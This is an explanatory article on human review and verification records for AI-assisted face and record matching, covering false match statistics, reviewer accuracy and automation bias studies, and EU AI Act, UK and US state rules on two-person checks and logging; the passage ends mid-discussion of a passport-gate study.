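# Human verification records for AI-assisted identity and record matching

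## What a match is and why someone has to check it

A verification record is a stored account of who checked a match proposed by software, what they saw, what they decided and why. Police forces search faces and fingerprints against databases of known people. Benefit agencies, election offices and banks do much the same with names and dates of birth. The software lists the stored entries that most resemble the search data, and the organisation usually asks a person to look at them before it acts, but both the software and the person can be wrong.

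### From a bank counter to an arrest

Suppose a man walks into a bank, presents a forged identity card and withdraws 9,000 dollars from another customer's account. A camera above the counter films his face. A week later the bank discovers the fraud, and a detective picks a still from the footage. That still is the *probe*, which is the image, fingerprint or personal data that someone searches against a database. The *reference database* here is the state's file of five million driving licence photographs, each with a name and address.

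Someone first has to decide whether the still is good enough to search with. Under the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Investigative Searches* policy, trained reviewers make that decision. This matters because poor images can produce false matches. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, note that when image quality is poor, systems with near-perfect accuracy on good photographs can wrongly report a match in more than 20% of searches for people who are not in the database.

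The software turns the probe into a template, a numerical description of the face, and compares it with the template of every licence photograph. Each comparison yields a *similarity score*. Each vendor uses its own scale, so a score of 0.71 from one product can't be compared directly with 0.71 from another. For this reason, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) had to align four commercial products by their error rates in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. An operator can set a *threshold*, the score above which the system reports a match. A higher threshold produces fewer *false matches* (reported matches between two different people's data) but misses more true matches.

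In criminal investigations the threshold is often zero. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) describe the practice in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these products. The software returns however many candidates the investigator asks for, and a person always reviews them, because a true match can have a low score. In thousands of their test searches, the right photograph ranked first but scored too low to pass a strict threshold. NIST (2019) had earlier found that scores were too weak to separate true from false matches in at least 5% of images, so a human had to decide. But more recent official advice, in DHS, DOJ and OSTP's *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), a joint report of the US homeland security and justice departments and the White House science office, recommends a minimum threshold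 that police override only in urgent circumstances. Reviewers would then see fewer lists with no likely match, but police would lose some real leads.

The detective's search returns a *candidate list*, a ranked set of possible matches. A licence in the name of Peter Hale ranks first. A *reviewer* then makes the *human check*, personally comparing the probe with the candidate before anyone acts on the match. The reviewer can conclude that the pictures show the same person, that they show different people, or that they are too poor to support a decision. Grother and colleagues point out that the software is not built to rule anyone out, because a low score can come from two different faces or from a bad photograph of the same face.

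The reviewer thinks Hale is probably the man at the counter. This gives the detective a lead. DHS, DOJ and OSTP advise police not to treat a candidate as the sole basis for an identification or for probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest in the United States. So the detective looks for evidence that does not depend on the face, such as fingerprints on the withdrawal slip, the location of Hale's phone, and Hale's account of where he was. If that evidence also points to Hale, she asks for a warrant and arrests him. In several real cases, police arrested the wrong person after doing little to check the match.

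### A ranked list always has a first place

While the man was still at the counter, the bank could instead have compared his face with the photograph on file for the account holder. This is a *one-to-one comparison*, which tests whether a person is who they claim to be. The legal term is biometric verification, which is unrelated to the verification record. The system checks against one reference photograph and can report no match when the person at the counter is an impostor.

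The detective's search is a *one-to-many search*, in which nobody has claimed a name and the software goes through the whole database to find out who the man is. She cannot know beforehand whether he is in it. If he holds a licence from another state, or none, the right answer is missing, but the software still ranks the five million others. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) state in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* that any probe is guaranteed to return some image in first place. According to Grother and colleagues, the false positive rate for people outside the database is therefore 100% when the list has a fixed length. Hale's first place means only that no other licence photograph scored higher than his.

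A threshold lets the system return an empty list when nobody scores well, but a threshold set on good images can fail on poor ones. Pangelinan and colleagues tested this with police booking photographs of 2,123 men, searched against databases of up to about 13,000 people. They set the threshold on good images, then blurred the probe images or cut their resolution. As quality fell, the system still rejected nearly everyone who was not in the database, but it recognised fewer than 2% of those who were, so it produced almost no leads. Resetting the threshold for each level of quality worked far better, but this is not possible in practice because the conditions of the next probe are unknown.

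Their alternative is to run ten separately trained matching programs and accept a result only if all ten rank the same person first. For people who were in the database, a unanimous answer named the right person 97 to 100% of the time. With the most degraded probe images, however, the ten agreed for only about 28 to 46% of the people they should have found. For people who were not in the database, the ten still agreed on the same innocent lookalike in roughly 2 to 8% of searches. The programs also shared a design and a set of training images, so it is unclear how well the result applies to a mix of commercial products. Requiring agreement is a better filter than a fixed score, but someone still has to check the matches that pass.

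### Why a larger database gives more false matches

If the licence system runs at a false match rate of one in a million, then on average one in every million comparisons between photographs of different people will score above the threshold. Edakoth and colleagues tested commercial products at settings from one in 1,000 to one in a million, so this is the strictest setting they tested.

If the man at the counter has no licence, the search compares him only with other people. With *N* photographs and a false match rate *p*, the expected number of false matches is *N* × *p*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

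| Photographs in the database | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 49,000,000 | 49 | practically certain |

The last row is realistic. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that police in Michigan searched a database of 49 million photographs in a case that ended in a wrongful arrest. At the same setting, the one-to-one comparison at the bank would wrongly accept one impostor in a million. The software is the same in both cases, but the search gives it more chances to make a mistake.

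To keep false matches rare in a large database, the false match rate per comparison has to be tiny. Grother and colleagues give an example with 12 million people in the database and 331,201 searches for people who are not in it, which makes nearly 4 trillion comparisons. If one search in 400 returns a false match, there will be about 828 false matches, or about one per 5 billion comparisons. With the best products of 2021, lowering the rate further made misses rise steeply, because the scores of twins and lookalikes overlap with those of poor or old photographs of the right person. Products have since improved, and Edakoth and colleagues say that, on good images, modern ones miss fewer than 1% of true matches at a false match rate under one in a million. Even at one in a million, searching a file of five million licences for someone who is not in it would return about five false matches.

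The calculation wrongly treats every pair of strangers as equally likely to match. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) cites earlier findings that false positive rates can differ between demographic groups by a factor of ten or even a hundred. DHS, DOJ and OSTP say that many recent systems have narrowed these gaps significantly. Even so, the single rate on a product's data sheet is an average and may be a poor guide to a particular search. Argueta and colleagues note that the number of people in the database from the probe's own demographic group matters more than the total, so doubling the number of men makes searches for men less accurate and barely affects searches for women.

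The size of the database also affects who ranks first in the results. Argueta and colleagues took booking photographs of eight Black men and searched each face against databases of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images, leaving out the man's own pictures. The top result was always an innocent person, and he looked more like the suspect as the database grew, with the mean similarity score rising from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41. The researchers then put each lookalike in a photo lineup with five "fillers", photographs of other people. The witnesses, 104 students who had first studied pictures of the real suspect, picked the lookalike from the two smaller databases in 8 to 9% of lineups and the one from the largest in 20%. The share who correctly said that the suspect was absent fell from just under 60% to 37.5%.

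In lineups from the smallest database, students chose the average filler about 6% of the time, so the lookalike hardly stood out. In lineups from the largest, they chose the lookalike more than twice as often as the average filler. The paper also claims that larger databases make mistaken witnesses more confident, but this has weaker support, because confidence was higher with 24,000 images than with 5,000 but not significantly higher than with 500. The experiment used only eight suspects, and the largest database came from a later edition of the photograph collection, so the exact size of the increase in mistaken identifications is uncertain. A reviewer with both pictures on a screen also has an easier task than a witness working from memory. But the reviewer faces the same problem of lookalikes, and a licence file of five million contains far closer ones than any in this experiment.

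### Three questions in one match

When the reviewer decides that the probe and the licence photograph match, people down the line tend to hear that Peter Hale robbed the bank's customer. That conclusion depends on three separate answers:

- Do the two images show the same person?
- Does the reference record carry that person's right name?
- Did that person do the act in question?

A face check answers only the first.

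The search software never tests whether the name on a record is correct. In the set-up that Grother and colleagues describe, the algorithm receives the images and a pointer to each record, and the name is whatever the licensing office entered. They found that real databases contain people filed under two identities, single photographs filed under two identities, and many kinds of clerical error. The name could also be wrong in the bank case, since a man who forges identity cards may well have obtained a licence in a stolen name. The reviewer would then be right that the faces match, but the police would arrest the real Peter Hale, who is another of the fraudster's victims. Comparing the two photographs more carefully would not prevent this. The detective would have to check the application papers at the licensing office.

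Even if the match is correct, Hale may not have committed the act. The clocks on the camera and the bank's computer might disagree by two minutes, so that the still shows the next customer in the queue. Hale would then be the man in the picture and his licence would be in order, but all he did was pay in a cheque. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Privacy Policy* (2022) requires every result to carry a warning that it is an investigative lead and not a positive identification. The warning treats any involvement of the person as a separate issue.

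Showing Hale's photograph to the bank clerk is a weaker way to settle the third question than it seems, because the clerk would be judging a face that the software chose for its resemblance to the culprit. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece from October 2026, argues that a witness who picks the lookalike adds no independent ground for suspicion. As a test, it proposes taking the suggested name out of the case file and seeing what reliable evidence still connects the person to the offence. Indiana has written part of this into law. Under a 2026 statute that Argueta and colleagues quote, police who identify a suspect by face recognition may not hold a lineup unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime.

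Matching by name and personal data works the same way. A name and a date of birth form the probe, software scores it against official records, and a person decides whether the doubtful pairs match. Again, two records can belong to the same person while one of them is wrong about what that person did or is entitled to.

### What the record is for

Suppose the police arrest Hale, and he turns out to have been in hospital on the day of the fraud. The verification record then has four uses.

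A verification record lets others reconstruct the decision. Hale's lawyer will want to know how his name came up. A checklist from Courthouse Libraries BC, a law library service in British Columbia, suggests asking whether police used face recognition without disclosing it, whether the probe image was fit for analysis, and whether a second reviewer checked the match without knowing the first one's decision. A reviewer who has since looked at hundreds of other faces is unlikely to remember these details without a record.

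The record also helps to correct the error. By the time Hale is released, his name may be in several files, and Eurasia Review warns that a weak identification does not become stronger when it is copied between agencies. If the record shows who received the match, the police can tell each recipient to withdraw it.

Supervisors need many records because one wrong decision may be bad luck, but a few hundred records can show that a reviewer confirms the first-ranked candidate nearly every time. An *audit log*, a system's automatic, time-ordered record of events, provides some of what supervisors need, and DHS, DOJ and OSTP recommend that police keep detailed ones. A log may show that the reviewer opened Hale's photograph at 10:14 and pressed "confirm" at 10:15, but it will not show which features she compared or whether she had doubts.

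The remaining use of a record is to assign responsibility. The detective chose the still, the reviewer judged the faces, the licensing office supplied the name, and a supervisor may have approved the request for a warrant. Without a record, each of them can say that the computer produced the match. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center starts its record before the search by requiring an outside investigator to give a name, an agency and a lawful reason for the request.

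## Legal duties to check a biometric match and log who did it

The Indiana centre asks for a name and a reason because its own policy requires it. In the European Union, the AI Act, a 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, will soon impose stricter rules. With some exceptions, at least two people will have to confirm a face match before an organisation acts on it, and the system will have to be able to log who they were.

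The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If the bank fraud had happened in an EU country, the company behind the face search software would be the provider and the detective's police force would be the deployer.

### When the duties begin

The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for face search and the other uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk systems. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an article in a directory of law firms, attributes the postponement to delays in both the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the Act. The new date does not depend on when the standards are finished.

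A system already on the market before the start date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that buys its software in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years after the start date before the two-person rule applies. A private stadium that keeps an old system unchanged might never come under the rule.

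### Which matches the rules cover

The two-person rule and the Act's list of minimum log entries both apply to *remote biometric identification*. The Act defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this definition to dozens of examples, including the following.

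| Situation | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A border gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip | No | One-to-one comparison |
| The same gate also searches the face against a criminal database | Yes | The gate now identifies people as well |
| A number-plate reader looks for a suspect's car | No | No biometric data |
| Police search a face from a burglary camera against a database | Yes | The person takes no active part |
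| Police search a fingerprint left at a crime scene | Yes | The person takes no active part |
| Police search a photograph taken in custody | No | The suspect takes an active part |
| A camera at a stadium entrance looks for banned fans | No | Visitors step in front of it to get in |
| Police search faces from the stadium's ceiling cameras after a fight | Yes | Visitors take no active part |

These duties depend on whether people knowingly present themselves to the sensor, not on whether the search is one-to-one or one-to-many. The Commission excludes a power plant door that compares each visitor with everyone who has permission to enter, even though this is a one-to-many search. A sign telling people that cameras are running is not enough for a system to be excluded.

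Oddly, the Commission counts an arrested man as actively involved when police photograph him, although he has little choice. His picture will usually be sharper than a still from a bank camera, but the search can still return a lookalike. The draft also seems inconsistent, because its discussion of police searches lists samples taken in custody "with coercion" among the sources for identifying a suspect remotely. It is therefore unclear how the draft would treat a suspect who refuses to face the camera.

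Watchlists raise a similar difficulty. According to the Commission, a border gate that checks travellers against a criminal database is covered, but a scanner that checks visitors to a fenced-off city square against a list of terrorism suspects is not, provided that notices warn them and they have to stand in a marked zone facing the sensor. In both cases people walk up to a camera to pass, and software searches a list of suspects. The cases may differ because the traveller takes part only in the passport check and does not know about the second search, but the draft does not give this reason.

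A provider cannot avoid the rules by adding a human check, because the Commission classifies a system by its purpose and treats human oversight as one of the duties that follow from that classification. These biometric rules do not cover matching by name and date of birth, because it involves no biometric data.

An agency that skips a second check because of the custody example is relying on draft guidelines. Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not yet adopted them. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a post by a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission promised to adopt them by the end of the year. It also notes that the guidelines will not be law, though national authorities will use them as a starting point.

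### Two people before anyone acts

Article 14 requires providers to design every high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing it against other evidence.

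For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also bars the deployer from taking any action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

"Action" covers more than an arrest. In the bank case, the detective wanted the location of Peter Hale's phone only because the software had ranked his licence first. On a literal reading, she would need two confirmations before requesting it. This is stricter than the common police practice of treating a match as a lead and checking it through further investigation. The stricter rule makes sense if the investigation can do harm, such as by exposing an innocent man's movements to the police.

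"Separately" is less clear. It could require a *blind second check*, in which the second reviewer does not know what the first one decided, or it could require only that each reviewer look at the images personally, even if the second can see the first one's answer. Article 14(5) does not specify which. A deployer that shows the first answer to the second reviewer can argue that it complies, but the second opinion is then less useful as an independent test.

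The paragraph also has no provision for disagreement between reviewers. If one reviewer confirms the match to Hale and the other rejects it, the police have only one confirmation and cannot act. But the rule requires confirmation by "at least two" people, and it does not prevent a supervisor from asking more reviewers until a second one confirms. A two-to-one split would then satisfy the wording of the rule, even though it leaves considerable doubt about the match.

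The rule also works indirectly, since it restricts what the deployer does but forms part of the requirements for the system's design. Under Article 14(3), the provider can meet those requirements by building a safeguard into the product, such as a screen that withholds the result until two people have signed in and confirmed it, or by specifying a procedure for the deployer to carry out. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but they remain free to organise their own staff.

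| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person check, Article 14(5) | Builds the check into the system or specifies it for the deployer | Follows the instructions and supplies competent people |
| Log entries, Article 12(3) | Builds a system that can record them | Uses the system as instructed |
| Keeping logs, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls |
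| Police searches of recorded material, Article 26(10) | No duty under this paragraph | Obtains authorisation where necessary, documents each use and reports every year |

If a provider's instructions omitted the second reviewer, the provider would be in breach. The deployer's position would be less clear, because its duty to follow the instructions would not by itself require a second check. Using only one reviewer would still be unwise, since Article 14(5) is worded as a limit on the deployer's own actions.

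The exception covers systems for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate. A police chief who is short of staff cannot make that decision alone. Without such a law, the detective's force needs two reviewers.

A law that lifts this requirement leaves the others in place. The force must still have a competent person overseeing the system, and Article 26(10) separately bans it from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a search of recorded material. The exception still covers the uses in which a false match can do the most damage, because a police force can lock up a person it wrongly identifies, while a stadium may turn a fan away.

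### What the system must be able to log

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The general aim is traceability, so that providers, deployers and authorities can detect risks and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, the European Commission's *Article 12* page gives a minimum list:

- the start and end date and time of each use
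- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people involved in verifying the results under Article 14(5)

For the bank search, a log that meets this minimum would include the period of use (10:02 to 10:16), the database searched (the driving licence file), the still used as the probe, and the names of the two reviewers who looked at the result. This falls well short of a verification record because the minimum does not require Hale's similarity score, his place on the candidate list, the other candidates or the reviewers' decisions. If one reviewer had rejected the match, the log could contain the same four entries.

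The third item depends on what counts as a match. If the system has a threshold, the log may leave out probes from unsuccessful searches. Police searches without a threshold are harder to classify. One reading is that every such search leads to a match, so the system must log every probe. Another is that there is no match until a reviewer confirms a candidate. The log could then leave out searches whose candidates reviewers rejected, and a supervisor could not work out how often that happens. Article 12 sets a minimum, so a provider can avoid this problem by logging every probe.

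### Whom to log when one reviewer is enough

If a national law exempts the detective's force from the two-person rule and a single reviewer confirms Hale, the system may not have to be able to log that reviewer's name. The fourth item on the list covers people who verify results "as referred to in Article 14(5)", and the exemption removes the check that Article 14(5) describes.

On a narrow reading, an exception that removes the duty to check a match also removes the duty to log the checker's name. Lawmakers tied the logging item to one particular procedure rather than requiring the name of anyone who checks a match, and the paragraph it cites also contains the exception. Where the exception applies, the system would have to record only the times, the database and the probe.

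The broader reading, that the reviewer's name still belongs in the log, is better supported. The exception lifts the requirement for separate verification by at least two people, and it does not mention Article 12. The list in Article 12 sets out what a type of system must be able to record, and it contains no exemption for the police. A provider that sells the same product to a stadium and an exempt police force has to include the name field for the stadium anyway. The log's purpose also supports this reading, because the reviewer's identity matters more when only one person checks a match.

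But the field for the reviewer's name may be left blank. Article 12 covers what the system must be able to log, and Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep the logs the system generates. Neither clearly requires an exempt force to enter the name of its single reviewer. The provider can fix this by making the name compulsory in its instructions, which the deployer must follow.

The European Commission's draft guidelines do not settle the question, since they deal with which systems are high-risk. In a footnote, the Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on human oversight and the other obligations. Those might give an official view, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding force. Meanwhile, a force that logs its single reviewer is safe on either reading.

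### How long the logs must last

Providers and deployers must each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets this duty for deployers, and Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets it for providers in nearly the same words. If the police run the software on their own servers, they will probably control the logs, but if the vendor hosts the service, the vendor may control some or all of them. If the contract doesn't say who must keep the logs, each side could believe that the other has kept them.

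Six months is a short time in a criminal case. If Hale's trial began a year after the search, a force that deleted its logs at the six-month minimum would have none to show his lawyer. The force could hardly claim that six months suited the purpose of a system for criminal investigations. But the Act doesn't specify a longer period, and other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can set a different one. Under a separate rule, financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

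These retention duties cover only logs that the system generates automatically. If the reviewer writes on paper that Hale's ears differ from those in the still, Article 26(6) does not require the deployer to keep the note.

### Police searches of recorded material

Article 26(10) adds duties for searches of existing material, such as the bank's footage. The Act calls these searches *post-remote* biometric identification to distinguish them from live searches. It bans police from running live searches in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack.

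Police need authorisation to carry out a targeted search of recorded material for a person suspected or convicted of an offence. The authorisation must come from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. Police do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

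The European Commission distinguishes the two kinds of search by what the police want to find out. A search is an initial identification if they want to know who someone is, and a targeted search if they already have a suspect and want to know where he is or has been. The detective could therefore search the licence file for the man at the counter without going to a judge. Once she suspected Hale, she would need authorisation to look for his face in footage from railway stations. The Commission would also require authorisation if she searched the footage to prove in court that he was at the scene.

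One of the Commission's own examples makes it less clear what counts as an initial identification. Police have pictures of a man from social media and ask an airport to search its cameras for him. The Commission calls this an initial identification, although the purpose is to locate the man, not to find out who he is. Only further searches for him after a match no longer count as initial. On that view, a police force could make its first search for a suspect's location without authorisation, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Commission's explanation.

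Where authorisation is necessary, the police must request it in advance or within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it. The Commission takes this data to mean the results of the search, such as biometric profiles and identifications. The police may keep the original footage if they obtained it lawfully, and they do not have to delete the reference database.

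A judge who authorises a search decides whether it is strictly necessary for the investigation, taking into account the people, places and period it covers and whether a less intrusive method would do. The judge does not check the match that the software returns, so a properly authorised search can still identify the wrong person.

Other parts of Article 26(10) apply whether or not the search needs authorisation. Police may not run untargeted searches, such as scanning everyone who appeared in a city centre over a weekend to look for offenders. They also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output. For further analysis, the Commission suggests, for example, checking whether the person was somewhere else at the time, which would have cleared Hale because he was in hospital.

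The deployer must also document each use in the relevant police file and show the documentation to the market surveillance authority or the data protection authority on request, leaving out sensitive operational data. This duty is separate from the automatic log, and the paragraph does not list what the documentation must contain or mention the reviewers. Deployers must also send both authorities annual reports, but a report may combine several deployments, so it need not show how any single match went wrong. Member states may pass stricter laws.

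### The unfinished technical standards

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding requirement. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

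The logging standard, prEN 18229-1, is still a draft, titled *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). CEN sent it to its national members for comment in May 2026, with a warning on the cover that it may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard. Its contents page lists a section on remote biometric identification that follows the list in Article 12: the period of use, the reference database, the input data and "Natural persons involved in review".

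"Review" is a looser word than the Act's "verification" and could easily include a single reviewer in an exempt police force. That fits the broader reading of Article 12, but a heading is weak evidence, and a standard cannot change what the Act requires.

The draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, a general international standard on logging for AI systems, which CEN-CENELEC cite as a final draft. As of October 2026, neither document gave providers a presumption of conformity, so a vendor designing its log now has to work from Article 12 and accept that the details may change.

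### Police logs in the EU and the UK

EU police already have a logging duty under an older law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which governs how police and other criminal justice authorities handle personal data. Article 25 tells member states to require logs whenever someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data in an automated system. Logs of consultation and disclosure must make it possible to establish the reason, date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data and who received it.

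This makes the dispute over Article 12 less important in practice. If an exempt force has a single reviewer and she opens Hale's record, the Directive's log should normally contain her name. But an officer can consult a record without verifying a match. If three officers opened Hale's file on the same morning, the log would not show which of them, if any, had compared the faces. The Directive also doesn't apply to the stadium or the bank, because it covers only authorities that deal with crime.

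The Directive has one advantage over the AI Act's list, because it requires logs to show a reason. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 copied this rule in section 62, which made police logs show the justification for consulting or disclosing data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed this duty. The government argued that an officer who misuses a database is unlikely to enter an honest reason. The log must still make it possible to establish the date and time and, so far as possible, who looked at the data.

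That point is fair for deliberate misuse but weaker for honest mistakes. If a reviewer opened Hale's record because a colleague had told her he was the culprit, a truthful entry would show that her check was not independent. British police can still record reasons as a matter of policy, but section 62 no longer requires them to.

### State laws in the United States

State laws in the US vary, and Washington's 2020 statute (chapter 43.386 of the state code) comes closest to the EU rule. State and local agencies that use face recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects must subject those decisions to "meaningful human review". The statute defines this as review by one or more people who have completed the training it requires and have the authority to change the decision.

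Washington therefore requires only one trained reviewer, while the EU requires two. The Washington duty also seems to begin later in an investigation, because it applies to decisions with significant effects. An arrest would probably trigger it, but the request for Hale's phone location might not. The statute separately bars police from using a face recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause. Agencies must keep records good enough for public reporting and for audits of their own policies, so they have more freedom over what to record than a provider has under Article 12.

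Under Maryland's 2024 statute, a face recognition result can help to establish probable cause or a positive identification only if additional, independently obtained evidence supports it. The statute also limits the crimes for which police may use the technology and requires prosecutors to tell the defence about its use. In the bank case, the detective could not obtain a valid warrant in Maryland by having two more colleagues agree that Hale looked like the man in the still. She would need independent evidence, such as the fingerprints on the withdrawal slip. Indiana's 2026 restriction on lineups follows the same principle.

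## How many wrong matches people catch

Lawmakers who require a human check rely on the reviewer to notice when the software is wrong. Edakoth and colleagues tested how often people do this by showing 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial software had wrongly matched. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the least strict of three security settings and 21% at the strictest. They recognised only 67% of the true matches, so they would have rejected a third of the software's correct answers.

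These volunteers saw good photographs and did not know the software's result. In other experiments, people who saw the software's result were more likely to agree with it, even when it was wrong.

### Testing people on the software's own mistakes

Edakoth and colleagues ran photographs of 2,087 people, excluding twins, through four commercial products. For each product, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These thresholds divide the false matches into three bands. A pair in the lowest band passes at the one in 1,000 threshold but not at one in 10,000, while a pair in the highest band still passes at one in 100,000.

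The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band and added three true matches per product that had only just passed the one-in-a-million threshold. Each volunteer judged the 12 pairs from one product on a seven-point scale, from absolute certainty that the people were different to absolute certainty that they were the same. There was no time limit, and most volunteers finished within ten minutes.

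Results differed by product. Edakoth and colleagues report them as statistics of sensitivity and bias, which convert to these approximate shares of false matches accepted:

| Product | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| All four | 8.5% | 10% | 21% |

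The four products were about equally accurate on their own, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that people find C's strictest errors much harder to catch than A's. The paper recommends that buyers also test how well people catch a product's mistakes. That is sensible, but the evidence for its ranking of these four products is weak, because each product's figure rests on three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each set, so the rates are fairly precise for those faces, but other pairs from the same products might have produced a different order.

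### Why a stricter threshold leaves harder errors

Raising the threshold first removes false matches between people who look only loosely alike. The false matches that still reach reviewers are the closest lookalikes, and these tend to fool people too.

A stricter threshold still lets fewer errors through in total. Suppose the software makes ten million comparisons between different people. At a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000 comparisons, it reports 10,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them let 850 through. At one in 100,000, it reports only 100, and reviewers who accept 21% let 21 through. But each innocent person still on the list has less protection, because reviewers are more than twice as likely to confirm the match. A manager who tested reviewers at the looser threshold and then tightened it would overestimate the share of false matches they catch.

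Wrong matches may be even harder to catch when police search a large database. The experiment drew its lookalikes from about 2,000 people, whereas the search that led to Peter Hale covered five million licences. Edakoth and colleagues had too few false matches above the one-in-a-million threshold to test them, but they expect people to do worse on those matches.

The experiment's photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, so reviewers working from camera footage would probably make more mistakes. But the pairs were the hardest in each band, and people would probably catch more wrong matches among typical pairs. Nine of the 12 pairs showed different people, which may have made volunteers readier to answer "different" than they would be in a job where most matches are correct. The researchers also counted "I am not sure" as a rejection, whereas an unsure reviewer in a police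 office might pass the match on as a possible lead.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists distinguish two reasons why a reviewer might accept a false match. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell pairs of the same person from pairs of different people. *Response bias* is a tendency to favour one answer, and it depends on how alike two faces must look before the reviewer calls them the same. A reviewer who lowers that standard accepts more true matches and more false ones, but is no better or worse at telling them apart.

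Both can be calculated from *H*, the share of true matches the reviewer accepts, and *F*, the share of false matches the reviewer accepts. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero.

- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A *d′* of zero means the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of pair apart. A positive *c* means the reviewer leans towards "different". In the experiment with 801 volunteers, *H* was 67%, which gives a *z* of 0.44. In the lowest band, *F* was 8.5%, with a *z* of −1.37, so *d′* was 1.81. In the highest band, *F* was 21%, and *d′* fell to 1.24.

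The value of *c* also fell, from 0.46 to 0.18. The same true matches went into both calculations, so *H* stayed fixed and *c* had to fall when *F* rose. Edakoth and colleagues interpret the fall as volunteers applying a less cautious standard to the hardest pairs. However, the volunteers saw the pairs in random order and did not know which band a pair came from, so a simpler explanation is that they kept one standard throughout and the hardest pairs looked more alike.

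### What the software's answer does to the reviewer

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used these measures to test how a label changes people's judgement. They gave volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another human. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the other label for the rest, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

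| Label | False matches accepted | True matches recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The labels hardly changed sensitivity, but they did shift response bias. For ratings near the middle of the scale, the label could turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". This is measurable automation bias, but labels from another person moved volunteers' answers by almost the same amount as labels from a computer, even though volunteers more often reported distrusting other people than distrusting computers. A second reviewer who sees the first one's decision could be swayed in the same way.

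Average accuracy was about the same with and without labels, because the labels helped as often as they hurt. Reviewers in a real system don't get that balance, because the software has already proposed every false match they see, which is equivalent to labeling it "same person." Volunteers accepted the most false matches under that label.

The effect can be much larger when people have reason to trust the label. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated the screens that officers watch at automated passport gates. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs, of which only 15 showed different people. The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the other 20%.

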